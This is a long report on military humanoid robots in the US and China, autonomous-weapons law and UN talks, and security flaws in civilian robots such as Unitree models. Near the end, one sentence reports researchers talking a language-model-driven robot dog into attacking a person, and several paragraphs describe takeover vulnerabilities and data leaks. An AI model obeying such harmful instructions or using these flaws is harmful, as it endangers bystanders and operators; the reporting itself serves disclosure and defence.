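Companies submitted 103 proposals to the US Army's robot competition. Nine of the ten finalists showed their technology at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia, on 9 and 10 September 2026, according to 商傳媒's *美國陸軍機器人競賽評選贏家 推進人形科技軍事探索* (2026), a report from Taiwan. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, presented humanoids as part of a broader push for autonomous machines.

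Only one of the five winners described in InternetUA's *Військові США обрали найкращих бойових роботів-гуманоїдів* (2026) is a complete robot. It comes from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition and has shock-resistant actuators, ballistic protection and a control system that combines AI with human supervision. ACEs Group and Hydroplane supply power. RAS Labs makes fingertip sensors that detect pressure, shape and slipping, and Velocity Explorations makes software that turns a commander's intent into actions for the robot, which is roughly a planner's job.

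The rules allowed for two winning humanoids, and the Army had room for six in the final. The Army has not explained its choices, but most likely the parts impressed the judges more than the whole machines did. The emphasis on power also makes sense, because short battery life would rule out most patrols. The group behind the competition plans to work on power and energy limits next.

A robotics summit for military maintenance staff ran alongside the demonstration. The programme in NCMS's *Joint Summit Robotics in Sustainment* uses the phrase "Humanoid Augmented Warfare" but ties it to logistics, manufacturing and sustainment (keeping equipment working). The agenda is mostly about workshop tasks rather than combat.

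### Inspecting aircraft in Georgia

The most definite purchase is also for a workshop. On 1 December 2026, the US Air Force awarded $1,999,698 to Asylon, an American robotics company, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Air Force Bought a Dispatcher, Not a Humanoid* (2026). Asylon will add Digit, Agility's warehouse humanoid, to the robots that inspect aircraft at Robins Air Force Base in Georgia. The companies announced a "multi-million-dollar" contract, although the award was just under $2 million. Asylon has an earlier contract at the base, worth $2.34 million, for the inspection system that Digit will join, according to SBCC's *Innovative Small Business Asylon Robotics Advances Air Force Aircraft Inspection Modernization* (2026).

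In that system, drones photograph the upper surfaces of an aircraft while four-legged robots walk underneath, and software checks the pictures for scratches and damaged rivets. Digit is supposed to do detailed work with its hands. None of this involves a weapon, but getting aircraft out of the depot faster also makes them available for combat sooner.

The Air Force has a good reason to try it. The share of its depot maintenance that ran late rose from 31% in the 2019 financial year to 73% in 2024, according to US government auditors cited in 商傳媒's *美國空軍引進雙足人形機器人 投入戰機維修檢測* (2026). But inspection is only one cause of delay, and faster inspection would not shorten the wait for replacement parts, which may take weeks.

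The press release promises to cut inspections from days or weeks to hours, but the project's own target is to cut inspection time by up to 50%, with one operator supervising at least five robots. An Asylon executive told South (2026), in *Robins Depot Adding Humanoid Robots for Aircraft Inspections*, that a full manual inspection of a C-5 Galaxy, the Air Force's largest transport aircraft, takes four to six weeks. Halving that would leave two to three weeks. The two promises may use different starting points, since drones already do some of the work, but that can't fully explain the gap between hours and weeks.

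There is little evidence yet on either promise. Robots began visual inspections at the base in early 2026, operated by contractors while the base's own maintainers mostly watched. A depot official told South that the programme was still in "technology maturation", with the company visiting monthly to test radio coverage, battery endurance and software. The official praised Asylon, which had kept its robots running in bad weather at a 2025 showcase, but that was before Digit joined the fleet.

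Nexithon Technologies argues that the Air Force is really paying for the software that controls which robot goes where. HigherGov's *Humanoid Robotic Fleet Management*, a listing of the tender behind the award, supports this because its keywords include fleet management, task allocation and supervisory control. If Nexithon is right, the Air Force could keep the software and drop the humanoid, Digit, if it added nothing.

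One person cannot teleoperate five robots at once, so the target of five robots per operator requires the robots to do most of the work themselves. Digit has part of the control system this requires. According to NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot 'Digit' Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model*, Agility used NVIDIA's simulation software to develop Digit's balance and movement. The result is a whole-body controller, although the title calls it a foundation model, and it does not decide which panel to open. Whether a learned policy will make that decision at Robins is undisclosed. Fixed routines might be enough for an inspection that follows the same route around the same type of aircraft.

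In June 2026, the U.S. Air Force issued a tender, *Safe Falling and Failing For Humanoid Robots*, for a lightweight system that detects an imminent fall, softens the impact and helps the robot recover by itself. The intended uses are maintenance and the exploration of hazardous places. A humanoid that fell while inspecting an aircraft could damage it.

### Border patrols

Headlines overstate the evidence for humanoids on the US border. Wilkins reports, citing Fox News, that officials from the Department of Homeland Security have attended at least one presentation by Foundation, but he mentions no tender, test or contract. Pathak says his company is talking to nearly every national security body in the government, but a company looking for customers would seek such talks, and they don't commit an agency to buying anything.

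He argues for the robots on the grounds that drones and watchtowers have not replaced human guards, so there must be a gap between what those systems and guards can do. He is probably right about the gap. A guard can look behind a bush, talk to people and help someone who has collapsed from the heat. To fill the gap, a humanoid would need most of those abilities, which are harder to achieve than walking.

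Even walking such distances would be a problem. If a robot walks at 3 kilometres an hour on a two-hour battery, it can go about 3 kilometres from its charger before it has to turn back. A wheeled robot would get much further on the same battery wherever there is a road.

### What Chinese records show

China's interest is better documented, mainly because of a Reuters review of more than 100 procurement notices, academic studies, patents and other records, which Baptista published in September 2026. Most importantly, Reuters found no evidence that China has deployed an armed humanoid with an operational military unit. The Chinese military does not publish everything, so a secret programme remains possible. But the records Reuters found describe institutions still trying to get humanoids to work, which would be unexpected if armed ones were already in service.

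In an August 2025 study, researchers at a test centre of the National University of Defense Technology, the Chinese military's leading research institution, modelled an assault on a city building. In the scenario, six robots, which could be humanoids, robot dogs or unmanned vehicles, join two assault teams and clear the building room by room alongside human soldiers. The researchers modelled equipment they expected to exist within five to ten years. They did not specify what weapons the robots would carry, when they could fire or what they would do on meeting a civilian.

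Those omissions matter because a model of a building assault can produce almost any result if its robots always recognise an enemy. The study is evidence of what Chinese planners would like to have, but not of what a robot can do.

The same university held a student competition in June 2025 in which robots had to enter an area behind enemy lines, map it and locate targets. Another event involved identity checks and security patrols at military bases. Patrols are a more realistic first use, since a base has flat paths, charging points and no enemy fire.

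Procurement records give a better idea of what the military is prepared to pay for:

- In May 2025, it invited offers for one humanoid, with installation and training included.
- In September 2025, a notice with a university contact address sought a perception and "dexterous operation" system for humanoids.
- In June 2026, it set aside roughly $300,000 for a data-collection system for humanoids. The system is meant to record and label camera images, radar signals and movements, and to note which terrain the robots can cross.

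Reuters could not establish whether anyone had filled the 2025 tenders, or with which robots, so the tenders do not count as purchases. The data system is the most interesting item because, of everything in these records, it comes closest to training a robot foundation model. If the full sum paid for operators at $30 an hour, it would buy about 10,000 hours of recordings, as much robot data as π0 learned from, but the money also has to cover equipment and labelling. The mention of radar and terrain suggests that the first use would be teaching robots where to walk. General policies for handling objects need far more varied data.

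Officials have shown more enthusiasm for military humanoids than these purchases and tests reflect. In August 2026, robots at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing ran 100 metres faster than Usain Bolt. Two days after the games ended, the *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, urged researchers to move such technology from laboratories to military training grounds more quickly. A year earlier, the newspaper had discussed how humanoids might get authority to fire. In December 2025, one of the military's regional commands released an AI-generated video of robots, including humanoids, overwhelming Taiwan's defences.

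### Humanoids on show in Beijing and Zhuhai

In August 2026, Norinco, China's state-owned arms maker, brought a full-size humanoid called Fuxi to the World Robot Conference in Beijing. Its jobs include sentry duty, patrols, reconnaissance and work in dangerous places, according to Global Times' *NORINCO to debut Fuxi special-purpose humanoid robot* (2026). On sentry duty, it can identify people and raise an alarm.

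Fuxi comes with a teleoperation system called "external avatar", which Norinco built for humanoids weighing around 90 kilograms. Sensors record the operator's movements, software converts them to fit the robot's proportions, and the robot copies them in real time. SONIC can take its targets from a person's body in a similar way. Norinco also describes several Fuxis working in formation and planned to show a group inspecting a city at night, but it has not disclosed how much of this the robots do without an operator.

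Teleoperation avoids what Baptista calls the biggest challenge with humanoids, getting them to make every decision themselves. It keeps the operator out of danger but saves no labour, because each robot needs an operator whose movements it copies. It also needs a connection with very little delay, which is hard to guarantee inside a concrete building.

AVIC, the state-owned aircraft manufacturer, showed a humanoid called Fengxing-001. In Global Times' *Chinese firms showcase robots' potential in aviation, security and military applications* (2026), the company's staff say that two or three of these robots could load a missile onto an aircraft, a job that normally takes four to six people. This is hard to believe without extra equipment. AVIC says each robot can handle up to 15 kilograms, so three could handle 45, but even an American Sidewinder, a light air-to-air missile, weighs about 85.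 The robots might be able to guide a missile while a hoist lifted it.

Fengxing-001 jogs at 3 kilometres an hour, slower than most people walk. AVIC is testing the robot as a pilot, so far only in simulation. It hopes to turn old aircraft into drones by putting a robot in the seat instead of rewiring the cockpit, which its staff estimate would cost a tenth as much as a normal conversion. The job does not require walking, and they would remove the robot's legs for it. This use is one of the better arguments for building a robot with human-like arms and hands.

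The latest and most elaborate display came on 3 December 2026, when Chinese state television showed a camouflage-coloured "humanoid soldier" ahead of the Zhuhai air show, which opens on 7 December. It crawled, crouched and signalled a four-legged "robot wolf" to advance, according to 中华网's *中国人形机器兵亮相航展 展现无人化作战新力量* (2026). The report also featured a robot wolf that carries explosives and destroys itself in the attack.

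人民網日本語版's *中国の人型ロボット兵士が初公開へ* (2026), an article on the Japanese site of the *People's Daily*, reports that China's humanoid robot soldier can place a demolition charge and operate alongside three robot wolves. The robot copies the movements of an operator wearing a control device and can enter a dangerous area in that person's place. There are versions for engineers, scouts and troops who deal with chemical hazards. 박's *포복하고 늑대로봇과 협업"...中, 휴머노이드 병사 공개* (2026), a South Korean article, reports that these are prototypes and that the footage of them comes from a weapons test range. Nobody outside the programme knows whether any combat unit has the robot.

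The three accounts rest on the same state broadcast, so they do not confirm one another. The broadcast shows that China has a humanoid that can crawl and crouch, which modern whole-body controllers make possible. A person in a control suit could have directed every action, so the broadcast is not evidence that any of them were autonomous. A humanoid that places explosives is arguably armed even without a gun, but Reuters' finding concerned operational units, so a prototype on a test range does not change it.

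### Who doubts the humanoid form

Experts who doubt military humanoids have two objections, and better AI would address only one of them. The first is that the robots do not work well enough yet. Baptista says they use a lot of energy and are unreliable outside controlled demonstrations. Aaron Johnson, a mechanical engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told him that battlefields challenge a robot's abilities in unpredictable ways. Better training data could, in principle, help with that.

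The other complaint is that robots of a different shape could do the same work for less money. Juo-Min Chou, a researcher at Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, accepts that two hands and two feet could be useful in buildings, tunnels and ships once balance, perception and endurance improve. For simpler reconnaissance and supply work, she expects robots with wheels, tracks or four legs to be cheaper and easier to use in large numbers. A better model would not remove that advantage, because it could run on those robots too.

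Dennis Hong, who builds robots at the University of California, Los Angeles, argues that a robot is expendable if losing it saves a life. That is a persuasive case for using robots in general, but it is also a reason to avoid expensive ones. A commander who expects to lose machines will want the cheapest that can do the task, so a humanoid is worth its higher price only if it can do something a tracked vehicle cannot.

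Chinese state television took a view close to Chou's. It said the robot wolves do the scouting, shooting and escort work. The humanoid handles doors, stairs, vehicle hatches and control panels, which suit a human body and which a four-legged robot cannot manage. This division of labour is sensible, and it gives the humanoid a small part. The humanoid's tasks also depend most on skilled hands, where today's robots are weakest, so a person will have to teleoperate it until robots improve.

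Malcolm Davis of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute thinks humanoids are not yet practical on the battlefield but could be in five to ten years. The Chinese building study assumed the same interval. Neither forecast comes with a method, and similar forecasts in robotics have often been too optimistic.

Wang Yonghua, of China's Academy of Military Sciences, gave no date in a November 2025 commentary but listed technical breakthroughs, lower manufacturing costs and industrial-scale production as conditions. Production for civilian customers is already meeting the last of these. Chinese companies made about 95% of the humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025, according to BofA Global Research figures that Baptista cites. The breakthroughs Wang wants in movement, perception and intelligence are harder to achieve than higher output.

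## Who decides when an armed robot uses force

Even if engineers achieve those breakthroughs, and a humanoid can cross a street, climb stairs and open a door by itself, a person can still make every decision to fire. A machine can be autonomous in its movement or in its use of force without being autonomous in both. For example, a machine gun fixed to a post can select its own targets.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages (attacks) targets without further human intervention. The definition depends only on who makes the targeting decision, not on whether a learned policy, a fixed script or a teleoperator moves the robot's legs. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) treats autonomy as a matter of degree, measured by how much control the operator keeps over identifying, tracking and engaging targets. For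 example, a robot might find and follow people by itself and leave only the attack to a person.

The debate usually turns on three arrangements, often called human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop.

| Arrangement | What the person does | Term in US policy | Needs senior approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each attack | Selects the target before the robot fires | Semi-autonomous | No |
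| A person can stop an attack | Watches the robot and can intervene | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes, except for some defences against equipment, such as incoming missiles |
| No person is involved | Only activates the robot | Autonomous | Yes, except for non-lethal measures against equipment, such as jamming |

An operator with the authority to stop an attack can easily lack the time to do it. Suppose video takes 0.2 seconds to reach the operator, who needs 1.5 seconds to understand the picture, and the stop command takes another 0.2 seconds to reach the robot. If the robot fires within 1.9 seconds of choosing a target, the operator cannot prevent it. An operator watching five robots would need longer.

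A person can also approve targets without deciding on each attack. In July 2025, an article in the *PLA Daily* discussed humanoids firing at targets that a person has verified. This could mean that the person approves each attack by checking a particular man in a particular room just before the shot. But if the person verifies a description in the morning, such as "anyone carrying a rifle in this block", and the robot picks out individuals in the afternoon, the robot is an autonomous weapon system. The article also does not bind Chinese commanders.

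### The American rules

The United States sets out its policy in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It replaced a 2012 version that neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The 2023 text keeps that approach. Its central rule is that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic complains that neither version makes clear what level is appropriate. A commander who sends robots into a city block for an hour and lets them choose their targets could claim to have exercised judgment by picking the block.

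Developers must also test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request operator input. Operators need clear ways to switch its functions on and off, and the relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology. Explainability would probably be the hardest requirement for a robot foundation model to meet, because people cannot interpret the numbers that pass between its parts.

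An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. None of the exemptions for autonomous weapons covers attacks on people, so a humanoid that chose which people to shoot would need both approvals. But high-level officials can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", according to the Harvard clinic.

A humanoid can skip the senior review if it fires only at targets an operator has selected and has no autonomous mode. A humanoid with an autonomous mode needs approval even if its operators plan to keep that mode switched off. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially from the approved ones. If developers retrain a robot's model every few months, the meaning of "substantially" will largely determine how often the robot needs a new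 review.

These rules may already have changed. In June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new text. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that he was concerned a fast rewrite could endanger American troops and allies, and asked how the department would limit the risks if it cut testing or curtailed human judgment. Michael Horowitz, who helped write the previous administration's policies, was less worried and told Breaking Defense that there was "a lot more continuity here than change". The memorandum leaves the details to the Pentagon, so both reactions are reasonable.

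Congress may write some of the rules into law. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft in June that would require human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, and fail-safes that restore manual control. Each weapon would also have to keep records of its target selection data and logic, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft also urges the military to make the most of autonomous weapons. The House version was vaguer and left more to the Pentagon. Liang also notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding by two thirds for the office that would have to check whether the weapons work as intended.

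### The UN talks

The law of war already applies to armed robots, since it covers weapons of every kind. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and spare anyone who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight. These duties fall on people and states, not robots, so the people who send a robot must be able to meet them while using it.

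Governments disagree about whether that is enough. They discuss it mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. In 2023, the UN secretary-general and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked governments to conclude a binding treaty by 2026 (UN News, *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). They repeated the appeal in August 2026, and the secretary-general warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (The Irish Times, 2026).

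The CCW's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate a treaty. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the conference gave an expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. Members will decide only after that whether the text will be binding. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already governs the technology. Most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions.

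Delegates settled the final wording overnight. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at about two in the morning the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases, and by half past three delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed "prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold plainly wants a treaty and calls the outcome a veto for Russia and the United States. The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thöni, called it a significant achievement after ten years of talks. A diplomat from a country that supports new laws told Reuters, in *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), that the result was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

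About 100 countries wanted binding rules, Reuters reports, while the United States, Russia and Israel did not. In October, 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Supporters could write a treaty outside the CCW so that no single country could block it, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. Such a treaty would bind only the countries that joined it, which would probably not include the United States or Russia.

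Even strong rules would leave many armed humanoids legal. The ICRC (2026) wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, and wants the rest limited to "military objectives by nature". A tank is one by nature, but a house becomes a military objective only if, say, a sniper uses it. Under such a treaty, a humanoid could not choose which people to shoot, but it could still shoot a person an operator had selected.

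### A door, a surrender and a lost link

An unarmed humanoid might open a door so that the soldier behind the robot can shoot. The soldier picks the target, so the robot is not an autonomous weapon system, and Directive 3000.09 does not cover unarmed platforms. The robot can still influence the soldier's decision. If it opens the door too early, the soldier has less time to look. If its software marks someone in the room as armed, the soldier may have only a second to disagree.

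CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the definition should cover software that selects targets and commands weapons, as well as the weapons themselves. But the door-opening robot would fall outside even that definition as long as a soldier had to decide to fire, however much the soldier relied on the software. If the robot opened the door with an explosive charge, though, it would be using force itself, and whoever approved the charge would have to consider who might be behind the door.

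Suppose an operator approves an attack on a man with a rifle who is 50 metres from a humanoid robot. A bullet would reach him in less than a tenth of a second, but if the robot has to walk to him first, at 3 kilometres an hour, it takes a minute. If he puts down the rifle and raises his hands during that minute, shooting him would be illegal, even though the approval was sound when the operator gave it.

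Verifying the target does not solve this problem, because the situation has changed since the person checked it. The robot could recognise the surrender by itself, but then software would be making a legal judgment that the approval step was supposed to leave to a person. A safer design would let each approval expire after a second or two and make the robot request approval again before it fires. This fits the directive's requirement that a weapon stop or seek operator input if it cannot finish an attack within the intended limits. The design also requires a working connection to the operator.

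If the enemy jams that connection, the robot's designers have roughly four choices:

1. The robot locks its weapon and stays where it is.
2. The robot locks its weapon and walks back by itself.
3. The robot finishes an attack that a person has already approved.
4. The robot selects new targets.

Only the last option makes the robot an autonomous weapon system. Finishing an approved attack is still risky, because the man may have surrendered and nobody can call the robot off. If the robot can manage the route, walking back is probably the best choice, since it then decides only how to move and not whether to use force.

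Locking the weapon lets an enemy with a jammer disarm every robot within range. CSIS calls the link between robot and operator the "one critical weakness" of today's unmanned systems. Remote control also takes a lot of labour, typically three to six people for a single strike by a small attack drone in Ukraine. Both problems push armies towards letting machines decide when to use force, and CSIS wants the United States to start experimenting with autonomy now because Russia is learning from its own use. However, CSIS is inconsistent about Russia's progress. It reports that nobody has fielded complete autonomy on the weapon itself, but later says that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems.

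### The case against arming humanoids

Critics of armed humanoids rely on four premises. Three concern robots that use force without a human decision, and the fourth applies even if a person fires every shot.

Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, argues from experience in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) that telling fighters from civilians needs judgment. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in open sky or at sea, where there is little to confuse them, but a city street is harder. A child crouching by the road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers work out which from behaviour and context. Ramos doubts that more data or computing power would give software this ability.

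Even if recognition software is very accurate, many of the people it marks as fighters may be civilians when most people in view are civilians. Suppose 5 of the 100 people in a street are fighters. Software that recognises 95% of fighters and mistakes only 2% of civilians for fighters would mark about five fighters and two civilians, so more than a quarter of its targets would be civilians.

Soldiers make such mistakes too, and the best evidence is Ramos's own experience. In August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same place, and he authorised his men to fire. It was the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The human judgment that Ramos wants to preserve did not prevent the mistake, and he thinks software comparing the sensor feeds might have caught the contradiction. His story supports giving people better warnings,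 but it does not establish that they will always make fewer mistakes than machines. Settling that would require error rates for soldiers and robots in comparable streets, which are very hard to collect.

Critics also argue that learned policies fail unpredictably. In simulation, robot arms have reached for a bottle that was no longer there, and a robot with a rifle could make a similar mistake. A person's approval would not prevent all of these failures, because the robot still has to aim. The LimX OLI humanoid's joints have an average error of 4.42 degrees. An error of that size at the shoulder alone would move the aim by about 77 centimetres at a distance of 10 metres, so the robot could hit someone standing next to the fighter it had approval to shoot.

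Testing and improving the robot can make its aim more reliable, because engineers can measure the error and set a limit on it. A camera on the rifle could correct the aim, and the gun could stay locked until the sight was on the target. Testing helps less with choosing targets, because an enemy will look for situations that the tests left out. A thousand robots running the same model would also share its blind spots, so they could all make a mistake that only some of a thousand soldiers would make.

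Responsibility may also become unclear. One company might publish a model's weights, another might retrain them, and an army might add its own recordings before a commander sends the robot out and it kills a family. Criminal law usually requires intent or recklessness, and perhaps nobody in that chain acted with either. Ramos, by contrast, immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

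Defenders of autonomous weapons answer that the person who orders an attack is responsible for it, whatever the weapon. Directive 3000.09 reflects this view and requires those who authorise or operate such weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. This view is easier to apply to a commander who uses a robot carelessly than to one who had good reason to trust a thoroughly tested robot. The records that the Senate committee wants would at least help investigators find out what went wrong, even though there may be no one to blame.

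Robots may make war easier to start. Leaders hesitate to go to war partly because soldiers will die and voters will object. If robots are lost instead of soldiers, that reason for restraint disappears, while civilians in the other country face the same danger as before. The risk is the same if the humanoids are teleoperated.

But the same reasoning would count against body armour, field hospitals and long-range missiles, which also lower the risk to one's own side. Few people would deny soldiers armour to discourage wars, and protecting soldiers could also make it easier to intervene against a massacre. It is plausible that lowering the risk to soldiers makes wars more likely, but humanoids would add little to a change that drones and missiles began. The argument supports tighter political control over decisions to go to war better than it supports banning a particular robot.

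### The case for arming them

Supporters of armed robots point out that a robot need not fire in self-defence. If a car does not slow down at a checkpoint, a frightened soldier may shoot the driver, only to learn that the brakes were faulty. A robot could stand in the road and wait, because the worst outcome for the army is a wrecked machine. It could also approach a suspect for a closer look when that would be too dangerous for a soldier.

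Armies might not use robots so patiently. A commander with ten expensive humanoids may want to protect them, and soldiers nearby would still need protection. Directive 3000.09 already exempts some supervised autonomous weapons from senior review when they defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles. The exemption covers only attacks on equipment, but it shows that the Pentagon is willing to use force to save a machine. Having no life to lose does not ensure that a robot will hold back, so the restraint has to come from orders and software.

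Armed robots would also keep soldiers out of danger, which is the most straightforward argument for them. Nobody would mount a large operation to rescue a robot, as militaries sometimes do for people. CSIS reports that after Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the operation to rescue its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of people.

But unarmed robots can provide much of this benefit. A humanoid that enters a building first and sends back pictures spares a soldier the first and most dangerous look inside. In the fighting that remained, an armed robot would protect soldiers better, but it would do so just as well if an operator controlled the trigger. Protecting soldiers is therefore a reason to arm robots, but not to let them decide when to use force, except where the link to the operator fails.

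Third, robots could replace heavier weapons. Pathak, for example, proposes sending a humanoid into a building instead of bombing it. If the building holds one fighter and three families, a single aimed shot is better than a bomb.

The comparison assumes that the army would otherwise have dropped the bomb. It might instead have waited, tried to arrest the man or left him alone. Precise weapons can also make attacks more frequent. If a bombing kills eight civilians and a robot raid kills two, five raids in place of one bombing kill ten. The argument is persuasive for a single attack that would go ahead anyway, and much less so for a whole war.

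### What the human shape adds

Most of these arguments apply equally to an armed robot on tracks. A human shape raises further problems, most obviously that people may mistake the robot for a person. In smoke or at night, a wounded civilian might crawl towards it for help, or a medic might run under fire to rescue one that had fallen. A fighter might try to surrender to a robot that cannot recognise raised hands as surrender.

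Soldiers who expect humanoids in a street may also mistake a person in a bulky coat for a machine and shoot with less hesitation. Marking the robots would help, but an army that wants them to survive will prefer camouflage. The law of war forbids killing an enemy by pretending to be a civilian. An army that dressed an armed humanoid in ordinary clothes to get it close to its targets would probably break that rule, since people would have planned the deception.

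A humanoid's hands make it harder to require human approval before it fires a gun. On a robot with a mounted gun, firing can be a separate electrical signal, and engineers can wire in a lock that blocks it until a person approves. A humanoid holding an ordinary rifle fires by bending a finger. In a VLA, that movement is a number in the action chunk, produced by the same network that controls the hand when it turns a door handle. Software could block certain finger movements while the robot holds a rifle, but it would first have to recognise the rifle. An electronic lock in the rifle would be more dependable, but it would not help if the robot picked up a gun without one.

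Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed platforms. This exclusion is sensible for a cargo truck but hard to apply to a humanoid, which becomes armed as soon as it picks up a weapon. Regulators could consider what a robot has learned as well as what it is carrying. A humanoid trained to aim and fire a rifle is closer to a weapon than one trained only to move boxes, even if both are empty-handed. An army could add that training later, so regulators would have to repeat the assessment each time the model changed.

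## Hacked, monitored and misused civilian robots

An unarmed humanoid in an ordinary office can also be a security risk. Recorded Future (2026), a company that studies security threats, advises buyers to treat a robot as a networked device with "cameras, microphones, radios, cloud dependencies, and motors". A hacked humanoid could record the room it is in, as a hacked laptop can, but it could also walk into the next room and, once robots' hands improve, search the drawers. The manufacturer can change the robot's software remotely, and some of the robot's data may go to servers abroad.

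These features create four separate risks:

1. Someone spies on people through the robot.
2. An outsider seizes control of it.
3. The maker, or a government with power over the maker, keeps control after the sale.
4. The owner deliberately uses the robot to do harm.

Most of the public findings concern Unitree. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, this is mainly because its robots are affordable and easy for researchers to buy. The number of findings is therefore poor evidence that Unitree's robots are less secure than other companies'.

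### What data leaves the robot

In September 2025, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, in *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, reported that a Unitree G1 maintained a connection to outside servers without the user's explicit consent, sending them audio, images, spatial data and motor data. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* adds that transmission began within seconds of switching the robot on. The captured samples included sound, video, location and laser scans of the surroundings.

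Unitree, however, says its robots work offline by default and go online only if the user authorises it, according to Pandaily. The company says they then send only basic data, such as serial numbers and health status, to servers in Singapore or the user's own region.

Both sides could be right about when the robot connects if the test robot already had permission to go online. They disagree more seriously about what it sends. Data captured from a robot is better evidence than a company's description of its own product, but some doubt remains about the finding. IEEE Spectrum reports more cautiously that the data going to servers in China "could potentially include" sound and images. *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from the Czech research institute CIIRC, notes that nobody has independently replicated the security findings at scale across all versions of the software.

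An owner might not notice such transmissions. Compressed speech needs about 24 kilobits a second, so eight hours of it comes to only 86 megabytes. Eight hours of video at 2 megabits a second would be about 7 gigabytes, which is easier to spot.

Robots also send out data for ordinary reasons. If a large model runs on a remote computer, the robot must send it camera images. Developers have a commercial motive to keep recordings from homes and workplaces because they need varied training data. An owner who sees that a robot is sending images therefore can't tell from that alone whether they are for control, training or spying.

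### Taking control of someone else's robot

Also in September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw that let someone within Bluetooth range take complete control of four Unitree models: the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. According to the vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-35027*, which also credits Konstantin Severov, a hijacked robot could endanger the lives of operators and bystanders. The researchers said it could also take over other robots nearby without human help. Their published demonstration only restarted the robot.

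Makris told IEEE Spectrum that he had tried to warn the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2, but that they ignored him. The researchers first contacted Unitree in May. It stopped replying in July, and they went public on 20 September. Nine days later, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon.

In February, Laflamme's *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (2026) described two more flaws, which he and a researcher called Ruikai had found in the Go2. Both gave an attacker full control. In August, he published another two in the G1 EDU, a separate version of the G1 humanoid. These gave control of the computer that runs the robot's movement, according to *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026). Laflamme tested whether an attack could spread between robots, but only with two G1s in one room.

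Unitree handled this case better. It fixed a weakness in its cloud service in July, before Laflamme published, and released new robot software on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Laflamme praised the company's security team and earned $6,700 in rewards, though he has not checked the new software himself. In October, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) listed another flaw in the Go2, rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity. OffSeq knew of no attacks using it.

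Researchers have also made robots driven by language models accept harmful instructions, according to a report from the Black Hat security conference (Antipov, 2026, *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*).

Other makers have similar problems. Spanish researchers found flaws in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, an expensive robot with military customers. The flaws could let someone on the robot's local network watch through its cameras, steer it or lock out the real operator. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that Spain's cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, knew of no fix.

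### What the maker can still do

A company that sends updates to its robots can, in principle, change how all of them behave. This applies to American makers as much as to Chinese ones. Owners could remove this risk by blocking updates, but they would also lose security fixes, which would leave their robots more vulnerable to hackers.

The most direct evidence is a back door, or hidden way to gain access, that Makris found in the Go1, an older Unitree robot dog. CIIRC says the back door reportedly allowed remote control. ZME Science reports that students, company laboratories and defence contractors used the Go1, and that all three versions shared the same software design.

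Makris asks whether Unitree introduces such weaknesses on purpose or through sloppy development, and considers both answers "equally bad". They may be equally bad for an owner, but the difference matters to anyone judging whether a government is involved. Any attacker who finds a careless mistake can exploit it, including the maker's rivals, whereas a deliberate back door implies that somebody planned to use it. The public findings do not show which explanation is right.

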